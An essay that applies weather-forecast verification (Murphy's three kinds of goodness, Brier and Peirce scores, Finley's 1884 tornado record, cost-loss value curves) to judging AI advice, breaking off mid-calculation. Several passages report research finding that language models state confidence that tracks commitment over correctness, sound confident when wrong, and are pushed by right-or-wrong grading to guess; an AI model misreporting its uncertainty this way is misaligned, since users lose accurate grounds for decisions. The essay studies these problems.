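# Judging AI Advice as Meteorologists Judge Forecasts: Quality, Value and Their Limits

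## What meteorologists mean by a good forecast

Forecast verification is the branch of meteorology that assesses forecasts by comparing them with the weather that follows. Meteorologists have argued over how to do this since the nineteenth century, and have developed an unusually exact vocabulary for the ways a forecast can be good or bad. The vocabulary also applies to AI systems, which people now consult about illness, money, public policy and ethics. Here, an adviser is any person or system that gives a forecast, a recommendation or both, and the user is the person or body that has to decide.

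Suppose the mayor of a coastal town asks an AI system on Tuesday whether to evacuate before a hurricane due on Thursday. The system replies that there is a 30% chance of the storm surge topping the sea wall, that the mayor should clear the streets behind the harbour, and that the only road out floods early. The reply contains a forecast, a recommendation and a reason, and each needs its own test. By Friday, a tide gauge will show whether the water topped the wall. That reading can't settle whether the mayor should have evacuated, which also depends on the cost of evacuating, the number of lives at risk and how the town weighs the two. A neighbouring town with the same 30% chance and a hospital full of patients too frail to move might rightly stay put. Anyone can check today whether the road floods early, but even if it does, the system may not have used that fact to produce its recommendation.

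Some researchers who study AI advice now keep these parts separate. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) examines how language models, AI systems that produce text, advise people when the same odds are presented once as possible gains and once as possible losses. It uses separate fields to record the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain), a risk rating, the model's confidence on a scale of 1 to 5, and a brief explanation. With a single field for "the answer", nobody could tell a changed forecast from a changed recommendation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) gives models choices between two options, each with four attributes, and examines whether a model's explanation is connected to the structure of its behaviour. If it isn't, even a plausible explanation gives the mayor little information about why the system recommended leaving.

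### Consistency, quality and value

The standard account of what makes a forecast good comes from Allan Murphy, a meteorologist at Oregon State University. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three properties that people tend to run together:

- Consistency is the correspondence between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. A forecaster who thinks rain 70% likely says 70%.
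- Quality is the correspondence between forecasts and what then happened.
- Value is the benefit, economic or other, that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

Meteorologists still work with this scheme. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) uses it to frame 50 duty forecasters' views on judging weather models. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) starts from it to assess forecasts from machine-learning models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics.

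A forecast can have one of these properties and lack another. The online verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost certain to be right but of little use to anybody. In the guide's opposite example, a computer model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region, and they do occur there, but in different spots. The model would score badly on most standard measures, yet a forecaster writing the public bulletin might find its prediction very useful.

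In *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, Doswell and Brooks (1998) imagine a weather service that is always wrong. The day is dry whenever it forecasts rain, and the temperature drops whenever it forecasts warmer weather. Any sensible user would prepare for the opposite and do very well. The example is a little unfair to quality, which has several aspects. The service scores terribly on accuracy, but it separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, since it always labels wet days dry and dry days wet. The example does show that no single measure of accuracy can measure how useful a forecast is.

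Consistency and value can also seem to conflict. CAWCR's guide says that when missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, deliberate overforecasting may be justified despite the false alarms. But a forecaster who believes fog is 20% likely and announces 60% has made the airport's decision for it without saying so, and has misinformed everyone else who uses the forecast. Most of the apparent conflict disappears if the forecaster reports 20% and separately recommends that the airport prepare at that probability.

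Consistency is the hardest of the three properties to check from outside. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, call it the only one completely under the forecaster's control. They do not assess it in their own data because they had no access to what the forecasters privately thought. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) concludes more generally that nobody can assess consistency directly.

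The difficulty is different with AI systems. Whether a language model has beliefs at all is an open question, but researchers can look inside it and run it thousands of times. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran compared the stated confidence with a second signal, the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, adjusted to match how often the answers were right. The second signal was more closely tied to whether the answer was correct, while stated confidence was more closely tied to the model's readiness to commit. If that holds for advice, the 30% the mayor hears may partly measure how ready the system is to stand by its answer.

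*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require access to a model's internals. Researchers ask a model for a probability, have it choose an action, and compare both with the truth, which the model has not seen. If the stated probability is the belief behind the choice, someone who knows the probability should learn nothing more about the truth from the action. For hurricanes, the test would take all the towns to which a system gave a 30% chance of flooding and compare those it told to evacuate with those it told to stay. If the first group flooded more often, the system was acting on information that it had left out of the 30%.

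Murphy thought forecasts that leave out uncertainty altogether were very common, and Brown quotes him in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* as calling the practice "an extreme form of inconsistency". Language models do much the same when they answer questions. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no words of caution. Caution was more common in wrong answers than in right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), so it carried some information. But answers without it were still wrong 40.2% of the time, so a confident tone is a poor basis for deciding whether to evacuate a town.

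### Value comes from decisions

Palmer and Richardson (2014) open *Decisions, decisions…!* with Murphy's line that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value." On this view, a forecast gains value only by influencing its users' decisions. In their example, a governor must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city, and should do so when the probability of disaster exceeds the cost of evacuating divided by the loss that evacuating would prevent. A forecast that raises the estimated probability from 30% to 35% is worthless to a governor who would have evacuated at 10%, but it could matter a great deal to one whose threshold is 33%.

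The value of a forecast depends on both the forecast and the user, because users differ in what they can do. Doswell and Brooks give the example of hail, which can destroy a farmer's crop. Severe thunderstorm warnings generally come less than an hour ahead, when the farmer can do very little to protect the crop. Buying hail insurance does help, but that decision depends on how often hail falls in the district, so a better warning would hardly affect it.

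Value also depends on what the user already knows. Ben-Bouallègue points out that to someone who already has one forecast, another that adds new information is worth more than a higher-quality one that repeats the first. If the mayor already has the national weather service's surge forecast, an AI system that restates it slightly more accurately adds less than a less accurate system that identifies which streets drain badly.

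### Base rates and skill

High accuracy over the Sahara is no achievement, because the weather there is easy to forecast. Meteorologists correct for this with the base rate, which is how often the event happens over the whole set of cases. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow in particular can still state the base rate every day. Skill is the improvement in quality over a simple reference forecast of that kind, and the usual measure is

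skill score = 1 − (score of the forecasts ÷ score of the reference forecast),

for scores on which lower is better and zero is perfect. A perfect set of forecasts gets 1, a set that only matches the reference gets 0, and a set that does worse comes out negative.

The score is usually the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Brier introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), using an example of ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together. The modern version counts only the errors for "rain", which halves both scores but leaves the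 skill score unchanged. Nobody knows beforehand that it will rain on exactly three occasions out of ten. If the reference forecast had been 20%, based on an older estimate, it would have scored 0.44 and the skill score would have risen to 0.57, with no change in the forecasts being judged.

The choice of reference can matter far more than that. Brooks and Doswell checked 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City. The local forecast office was off by 2.80°F on average. This was a 58% improvement over the crude rule that today's high will equal yesterday's, but an improvement of about 8%, or a quarter of a degree, over the average of two computer-based forecasts that the office could already consult. Brooks and Doswell leave open whether that smaller improvement is worth anything to anyone.

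Skill scores also lack a neutral zero point. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that, for a large class of scores including Brier's, a score that rewards honesty must give different marks to different unskilled forecasts. The same system can therefore show negative skill against the base rate and positive skill against random guesses. They suggest calling a system skilful only if it beats the best unskilled forecast. A claim that an AI adviser "has skill" means little unless it specifies the task and what the adviser is being compared with.

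### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Brier worried that forecasters who know how their superiors will score them may find it easier to study the scoring method than the weather, and may end up "playing the system". Meteorologists call it hedging when forecasters report a probability other than the one they believe. Unlike hedging in the everyday sense of speaking cautiously, this can include exaggerating. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to hedge, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

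The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the probability the forecaster reports. In the forecaster's own estimation, the event happens with probability p, for a penalty of (1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a penalty of q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

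The forecaster can change only q, so the term p(1 − p), which comes from their uncertainty about the event, is fixed. The term (q − p)² is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score only by reporting p, the probability they actually believe, which is what makes the score strictly proper.

If a forecaster believes rain is 70% likely, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 1 raises the expected score by 0.3² = 0.09, to 0.30.

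If the penalty is the absolute difference, which looks just as reasonable as the squared difference, a forecaster who believes an event is more likely than not does best by calling it certain. The expected penalty becomes p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. At p = 0.7 this is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling until q = 1. The honest report, q = 0.7, has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of q = 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30.

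The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. It penalizes extreme forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily, and the penalty is infinite when an event happens that the forecaster had called impossible.

| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
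| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Improper scoring is widespread in AI testing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the best-known evaluations of language models and found that nearly all grade answers as right or wrong. Only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. If "I don't know" earns the same zero as a mistake, a model with a 30% chance of being right gains on average by guessing. Developers can choose better rewards when they train models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares strictly proper rules as rewards for AI forecasters, with the rest of the training unchanged. In theory, the same reported probability is best under every rule, but the rules differ in how much weight they put on errors in different parts of the range from 0 to 1.

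Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, give a reason for using proper scores that does not depend on anyone's motives, so it applies to machines even if talk of honesty may seem out of place for them. Under an improper score, a forecast can expect to score worse than a rival even if it is exactly right, which makes the score unsuitable for choosing between two systems, however they work. The proof that proper scores reward honesty, however, assumes an adviser who cares only about the score. A forecaster who badly wants the town to evacuate has a reason to exaggerate that no scoring rule removes.

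### What the framework assumes

All this rests on four conditions, which daily weather forecasting meets so well that they are easy to overlook.

A forecast has to define its event precisely, for example as "water above the sea wall at the harbour gauge before midnight on Thursday" rather than "serious flooding".

Somebody must later observe whether the forecast event happened. This observation is treated as the ground truth, but even in meteorology it contains errors. CAWCR's guide says that forecasters mostly ignore these errors, and can do so as long as they are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts.

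Evaluating forecasts also requires many similar cases. If the surge stays below the wall on Thursday, the 30% was neither right nor wrong, and Bröcker and Smith doubt that anyone can usefully evaluate a single probability forecast. The number of cases needed grows quickly as the evaluation becomes more detailed. Brooks and Doswell calculate that a full comparison of two forecasters of cloud cover, each using an eleven-step scale, involves 1,330 separate quantities. Pooling unlike cases gives a bigger sample, but good results on the many quiet days can then hide bad results on the few days that matter.

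The last condition is that users know roughly what acting costs and what they would lose by not acting, and that their view of both doesn't change while they use the advice. Doswell and Brooks note that some users of weather forecasts do not know their own costs and losses.

American tornado forecasts of the 1880s came close to meeting all four conditions, and today's European weather models meet them for thousands of users at once, each with different stakes. Other kinds of advice fail to meet one or more of them. Forecasting tournaments mix questions that have little in common. For a chatbot's medical advice there is often no recorded outcome, only the judgment of a panel of doctors. The results of business and personal advice arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of everything else the user did, and a government that adopts one policy never observes what the other would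 have done. Human extinction has no run of similar cases, and nobody would be left to record it. On a moral question there may be no agreed answer to check against, and some advice changes what the user cares about, which changes the stakes.

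## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884

In 1882 the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the country's weather service, put Sergeant John Park Finley in charge of a project to study tornadoes. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) describes a network of about 800 observers who reported tornadoes and other weather events. Finley wanted to do more than record past storms, and wrote that one aim of the work was to calm "any needless anxiety or fear" in the regions where tornadoes were most common. He began to forecast tornadoes in March 1884.

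Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs how the forecasts worked. Twice a day, Finley studied the latest weather map and declared conditions in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of no tornado. Most forecasts covered eight hours, and some in May covered sixteen. A tornado forecast counted as correct if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during that period. Finley admitted that there were too few observers to cover the districts and that some reports were still missing when he published. An unreported tornado would have turned a hit into a false alarm, or a miss into a correct forecast of no tornado, so the gaps could have made his results look worse or better than they were.

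The totals for March, April and May were:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* gives the same counts. The table has become the standard teaching example of forecast verification. Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, notes that it appears on the first page of a leading handbook on the subject and faintly on its cover.

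Finley reported his success as a percentage of correct forecasts. Over the three months he was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Within weeks, in an August 1884 letter to *Science*, a writer who signed only as "G." objected that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right at least 95% of the time (quoted in Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). On Finley's own figures, someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

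Always forecasting "no tornado" gets more forecasts right than Finley did because tornadoes were so rare, with a base rate of 51/2,803, or 1.8%. Someone who switched from Finley's forecasts to this rule would miss the 28 tornadoes he caught but avoid his 72 false alarms, for a net gain of 44 correct forecasts.

### The replies of Gilbert and Peirce

The geologist G. K. Gilbert answered Finley in the same journal two months after the original paper. He said Finley's "serious fallacy" was to assume that tornadoes and their absence were equally hard to forecast. Gilbert first tried leaving out the 2,680 easy successes, which gives 28 hits out of the 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, or 0.228. He then allowed for luck. Anyone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Taking these lucky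 hits off both the top and the bottom of the fraction gives

(28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

Finley had about 15 times as many hits as chance would have given him, so his forecasts did contain information about tornadoes, even though he would have been right more often by always forecasting "no tornado". Glahn reports that a much later statistical test by Ian Mason also found that the forecasts had some skill.

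In November the logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and that someone who knew nothing about the weather had made the rest. The measure of skill is the infallible forecaster's share, *i*. Suppose the ignorant forecaster says "tornado" on a fraction *r* of occasions, whatever the weather. Then the hit rate, the fraction of tornadoes that were forecast, is *i* + (1 − *i*)*r*, because the infallible forecaster catches every tornado and the ignorant one catches a few by luck. The false-alarm rate, the fraction of quiet occasions on which a tornado was forecast, is (1 − *i*)*r*, because all the false alarms come from the ignorant forecaster. Subtracting one from the other leaves *i*:

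Peirce's measure = hit rate − false-alarm rate = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

Finley therefore did as well as someone who is always right 52% of the time and otherwise predicts a tornado at random on about one occasion in eighteen. Always predicting a tornado or never predicting one scores zero on this measure.

The gap between Gilbert's 0.216 and Peirce's 0.523 comes mostly from how they treated false alarms. Gilbert compared the 72 false alarms with only 28 hits, so they lowered his score much more than Peirce's, which compared them with the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle soon proposed another measure, which gives Finley 0.142, and later remarked that removing the effect of chance from a mixed percentage like Finley's only made its worthlessness "less apparent".

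Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's skill score is the only one in the literature that suits events that are both rare and severe, partly because it penalizes a miss more heavily than a false alarm when the event is rare. They compare two sets of forecasts that are both 98.8% accurate. The set with five false alarms and one miss scores 0.823 on Peirce's measure, while the set with one false alarm and five misses scores 0.498. This ranking seems right for avalanches, their main concern. But the measure weights the two errors by the base rate alone. With Finley's base rate, one miss counts as much as 54 false alarms, whether a false alarm sends people to the cellar for an hour or closes a factory for a day.

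Peirce dealt with such consequences separately. The same short paper contained a formula for the average profit per forecast, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a medical paper that builds on the formula, gives it as

benefit = (*p* × hits − *l* × false alarms) ÷ number of forecasts,

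where *p* is the profit from a hit and *l* is the loss from a false alarm. For Finley the benefit is positive when 28*p* is greater than 72*l*, so a hit has to be worth more than about 2.6 times what a false alarm costs. The table alone is enough to calculate Peirce's measure of skill, but the benefit also depends on *p* and *l*, which differ from one user to another. The distinction between quality and value was thus there in 1884, more than a century before Murphy's three kinds of goodness.

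Others soon developed the second idea. In 1890 Nichols pointed out that forecasts should get credit only for what users gain beyond what their own experience and the usual weather signs already give them. Nichols also saw that a tornado warning could be justified at a probability too low for an ordinary forecast, because much more was at stake.

### When to act on a warning

The cost-loss model turns Nichols's remark into an exact rule. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to the early twentieth century. A user can protect against a harmful event at a cost *C*, which they pay whether or not the event happens. A user who doesn't protect loses *L* if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

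Suppose the event has probability *q*. Protecting costs *C* for certain, and not protecting costs *qL* on average. The user should therefore protect when *C* is less than *qL*, or

*q* > *C*/*L*.

The threshold *C*/*L* is the user's cost-loss ratio. The governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city was using this rule.

Finley gave no probabilities, but his record implies them. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts (28%) and 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado (0.85%). A user with a cost-loss ratio between 0.0085 and 0.28 should therefore protect only after a tornado forecast. With a ratio above 0.28, protecting costs more than it saves on average even after a tornado forecast, so the user should never protect. With a ratio below 0.0085, protecting is worthwhile even after a forecast of no tornado, so the user should always protect.

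Peirce's formula gives the same upper limit. In the cost-loss model, a hit saves the user *L* − *C* and a false alarm costs *C*. The ratio of the saving to the cost, (*L* − *C*)/*C*, is greater than 72/28 exactly when *C*/*L* is less than 0.28.

The distance between the two limits is 0.271, which H. H. Clayton later proposed as a score. Ebert and Milne reject it as a measure of skill because it groups cases by forecast and compares the weather that followed, whereas a forecaster's job is to fit the forecasts to the weather. Their objection is fair if the aim is to judge Finley, but users receive the forecast first and have to infer the coming weather from it, so Clayton's two percentages are the ones that matter to them.

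### Relative economic value

The limits show which users gain, but not how much. Relative economic value measures the gain as a share of what perfect forecasts would save:

relative economic value = (*E*₀ − *E*f) ÷ (*E*₀ − *E*p),

where *E*f is the user's average expense when following the forecasts and *E*p is the average expense with perfect forecasts. *E*₀ is the average expense without any forecasts, when the user knows only the base rate and picks the cheaper of two fixed policies, always protecting or never protecting. The result is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that save nothing, and negative for forecasts that leave the user worse off.

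Imagine a relief organisation that pays $500 to put a crew on standby in a district for one forecast period, and loses $10,000 if a tornado arrives when no crew is ready. Its cost-loss ratio is 0.05. Over Finley's 2,803 forecasts its choices would have cost:

- Never protecting: 51 × $10,000 = $510,000.
- Always protecting: 2,803 × $500 = $1,401,500.
- Following Finley: 100 × $500 + 23 × $10,000 = $280,000.
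- Perfect forecasts: 51 × $500 = $25,500.

Without forecasts the organisation would never protect. Finley saves it $230,000, perfect forecasts would save $484,500, and the relative economic value is 230,000/484,500, or 0.47. Only the ratio of cost to loss matters here, so the answer would be the same with $5 and $100. The same sums for other users give:

| Cost-loss ratio | Cheaper policy without forecasts | Value of following Finley |
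|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Always protect | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | Always protect | 0.15 |
| 0.018 (the base rate) | Both cost the same | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | Never protect | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | Never protect | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | Never protect | 0.20 |
| 0.28 | Never protect | 0 |
| 0.50 | Never protect | −0.86 |

Low ratios seem to be the most common. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model and judges it by relative economic value, gives 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. Finley's forecasts have positive value throughout that range.

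The value peaks at 0.523, Peirce's measure of skill, for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Peirce's two imaginary forecasters explain why. The infallible forecaster makes 52.3% of the forecasts, which gives any user 52.3% of the savings that perfect forecasts would bring. The ignorant forecaster makes the rest, and these can't add to the savings, because protecting on randomly chosen occasions is never cheaper on average than the better of two fixed policies, always protecting or never protecting. For most users it is more expensive, which pulls the value below 0.523. But a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate pays the same on average for either policy or any random mixture of the two, and so keeps the full 0.523.

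The same result can be derived algebraically. When *C*/*L* = *o*, where *o* is the base rate, following the forecasts saves *o*(1 − *o*)(*H* − *F*)*L* per occasion, where *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. Perfect forecasts save *o*(1 − *o*)*L*, so the ratio of the two savings is *H* − *F*. This holds for any yes/no forecast, whoever or whatever makes it. The value curves in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), for example, also peak at the base rate.

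Peirce's measure can therefore fail to show how useful the forecasts are to users away from the peak. If Finley had issued twice as many false alarms, 144 instead of 72, with the same 28 hits, the measure would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497. But the chance of a tornado after a tornado forecast would have dropped from 28% to 16%, and a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.20 would have lost by using the forecasts instead of gaining.

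### Why the percentage of correct answers can favour silence

In the cost-loss model, every false alarm costs the user *C* more than a perfect forecast would, and every miss costs *L* − *C* more. The percentage of correct forecasts counts both errors equally, which is right only if *C* = *L* − *C*, or *C*/*L* = 0.5. It therefore ranks forecasts by their value to a user for whom protection costs half of what it might save. That user would have been better off ignoring Finley's forecasts, but for most people deciding whether to guard against a tornado, *C*/*L* is far from 0.5.

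AI systems that warn of rare harms face the same problem. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* cites typical rates of 0.8% to 3.5% for bleeding after tonsil removal. A program that told every patient they were safe would be right 96.5% to 99.2% of the time but useless. The study instead calculates net benefit, which is Peirce's benefit divided by the profit from a hit, at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. These are the probabilities at which a doctor might watch a patient more closely or give drugs to stop bleeding. *Decision curve analysis* explains that the threshold determines both which patients get a warning and how much a false alarm counts against a hit. Researchers then compare the prediction model with treating everyone and with treating no one, the two fixed policies of the cost-loss model.

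At a threshold of 5%, each false alarm cancels 5/95, or one nineteenth, of a hit. Finley's 28 hits and 72 false alarms are then worth as much as 28 − 72/19, or about 24, hits with no false alarms, while never forecasting a tornado is worth zero.

A developer who chose between AI advisers by their percentage of correct answers would reject one with Finley's record in favour of one that never warned. Training on the same measure would push a system the same way, since a warning would improve its expected score only when the harm was more likely than not. Marking answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing, and when dangers are rare, the best guess is nearly always that nothing is wrong. Counting only misses is the opposite mistake, because it favours a system that warns about everything. Such a system catches every case, but its warnings don't help users tell danger from safety.

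The absence of a warning is also harder to record in a conversation than in a weather office. Finley had to write "unfavourable" 2,703 times. A chatbot that answers a question about a headache or a contract without mentioning any danger has in effect forecast no harm, but nobody may log that forecast. Part of the model can still be used without those records. Whether following the warnings is better than never protecting depends only on the hits and false alarms, so an evaluator need only follow up the people who received warnings. To find out whether it is safe to rely on the absence of a warning, the evaluator must also follow up people who were not warned, and a great many of them when the harm is rare.

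### What the model leaves out

The simple model assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. In 1884 a storm cellar could save a family but not the house above it. Richardson shows that the results still hold if *L* is only the part of the loss that protection can prevent. But this change can alter a user's decision. Someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.20 whose precautions prevent only half the loss has an effective ratio of 0.40, too high for Finley's forecasts to help.

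The model also assumes that users care only about their average expense over many occasions. A farmer whom one tornado would ruin may sensibly pay for protection at a probability below *C*/*L*. Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, a number for how good or bad each result is for the user. The user gives the worst result 0 and the best 1, and places the others by comparing them with gambles. Suppose a user is indifferent between paying for protection and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of the best result and a 10% chance of the worst. Protecting then has a utility of 0.9, and the user should protect when the event's probability exceeds 10%. This method doesn't require monetary values or an exact list of the consequences, but the user's preferences have to stay the same over time.

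In the model, each decision is independent of the others and has the same cost and loss. Real users, however, remember earlier forecasts. After several of Finley's 72 false alarms, a family might stop going down to the cellar, and the forecasts would lose their value for that family without any change in quality. The model also leaves out the option of waiting for the next forecast, which people often choose.

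Finley's figures also combine forecasts that varied widely in quality. Tornado forecasts came true in 6 of 43 cases in March and 11 of 25 in April, as did 8 of the 10 eight-hour forecasts for May. In March, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.20 would have done better to ignore the forecasts. There are too few forecasts to tell much about why quality varied, but an average over the three months can mislead someone who has to decide in one of them.

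Finally, the forecast has to be for the event that harms the user. Finley forecast tornadoes for large districts, but a farmer cares about a tornado on the farm. If a tornado in the district has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking a particular farm, the farm's risk after a tornado forecast is 28% of that, or about 1 in 3,600. Protection is then worthwhile only if it costs less than about 1/3,600 of the loss. Going down to the cellar may be worthwhile, but closing a business for the day probably isn't.

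G. E. Curtis, who examined Finley's forecasts for June 1885, suggested replacing the fixed districts with an area drawn on each day's map. He noted that a larger area would take in more tornadoes but might alarm more people for each one it helped. General Adolphus Greely, the head of the Signal Corps, was more pessimistic. He wrote in 1887 that a tornado's path was so small compared with a state or county that even a forecast known to be certain would probably do more harm than the tornado. Ebert and Milne report that official American forecasts did not use the word "tornado" for many years afterwards.

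## European weather models and the users who rely on them

Finley labelled each district "favourable" or "unfavourable". The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose forecasts reach about two weeks ahead, gives probabilities instead. Nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, so ECMWF runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting points, and the set of runs is called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs predict more than 20 mm of rain in a town on Friday, the forecast probability of that much rain is 30%.

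The ensemble's fifty runs use computing power that could instead produce a single, more detailed forecast. Whether the resulting probabilities justify this depends on the user. Richardson's *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2000) compares the ensemble with single forecasts by relative economic value, the share of a perfect forecast's savings that a user with a given cost-loss ratio gets from the forecast being assessed.

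### Value curves for probability forecasts

A yes/no forecast like Finley's produces one table of hits, misses and false alarms, but a probability forecast produces a different table for each threshold at which users might act. Users who act whenever the probability exceeds 20% get more hits and more false alarms than users who wait for 50%. To draw a value curve, an evaluator calculates the value of every threshold for every cost-loss ratio between 0 and 1, then plots the highest value for each ratio.

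Richardson's example covers forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain or snow in a day over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single forecast from ECMWF's model gave users with cost-loss ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the possible savings, but it gave nothing to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble was worth more than the single forecast to every user who could benefit, and it helped users with a much wider range of ratios.

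The single forecast fails users with the lowest and highest thresholds for acting, as Finley's did, because every yes/no forecast has a built-in level of certainty and suits users whose own threshold is close to it. With a probability, each user can choose the threshold.

The best threshold is the user's own cost-loss ratio, provided the forecasts are calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated, or "reliable" as meteorologists also say, when events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Users of calibrated forecasts can't do worse on average than if they knew only the base rate, because at every stated probability they take the action with the lower expected cost. They also can't do worse with the probability than with a yes or no derived from it, since they could derive the same answer themselves.

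Palmer and Richardson found the same pattern for more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. Both four and six days ahead, the ensemble was worth more at every cost-loss ratio than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, a single run with finer detail. Forecasters can make the single run more valuable by adding the usual spread of its past errors, which turns it into a probability forecast, but Palmer and Richardson report that the ensemble is still better in the medium range. At 24 hours ahead, most users still gained more from the ensemble in NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, which tests forecasts of the pressure pattern high above the northern hemisphere, but users with cost-loss ratios between 0.2 and 0.5 did not.

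Richardson also found that for many users the ensemble was more valuable than a single forecast made closer to the event. He estimated that the extra information was as beneficial as many years of improvements to the model and to the way it takes in observations.

The number of runs matters most to users with low ratios. With ten runs, the lowest probability above zero is 10%, which is too coarse for someone who should act at 2%. Standard measures of skill differed little between 10 runs and 50, yet a range of users benefited substantially from the larger ensemble. Richardson found potential gains from ensembles of several hundred runs in an idealised calculation for an event with a base rate of 1% and users concentrated at low ratios.

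AI weather models could make ensembles of that size practical because they take little computing power to run once trained (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026, *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*). *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) presents a small AI model that outperforms operational ensembles on relative economic value. But for rain, wind and upper-air pressure, the models it compares provide little or no value at cost–loss ratios below 0.01.

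Different warnings of the same event can suit different users. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) compares several ways of flagging unusually heavy rain. Two of them, the crossing-point forecast and the Extreme Forecast Index, were worth about the same to most users, but the index was better for users whose protection costs nearly as much as the loss it prevents.

An adviser who says only "act" or "wait" has the same limitation as a single forecast. The advice has a built-in threshold, which the user may not know, and it suits people whose stakes match that threshold. Giving a probability removes this limitation, but users who don't know their stakes may need help working them out before they can use it.

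### When the more accurate forecaster is worth less

Allan Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer showed in 1987 that a forecast can become more accurate but less valuable to some of its users. As Doswell and Brooks explain the argument, a forecast can improve on one measure of accuracy while getting worse in the aspect that matters to a particular user. In their example, a forecaster raises the hit rate simply by forecasting the event more often. This would hurt a user who suffers mainly from false alarms.

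The same thing can happen with calibrated probabilities and a proper score. Imagine two forecasters who each give the probability of frost on the same 1,000 nights, 200 of which turn out frosty:

| Forecast | Nights | Frosts |
|---|---|---|
| A says 60% | 250 | 150 |
| A says 6.7% | 750 | 50 |
| B says 40% | 500 | 200 |
| B says 0% | 500 | 0 |

Both forecasters are calibrated. For a group of nights on which a calibrated forecaster says *p*, the mean squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), so the Brier scores are

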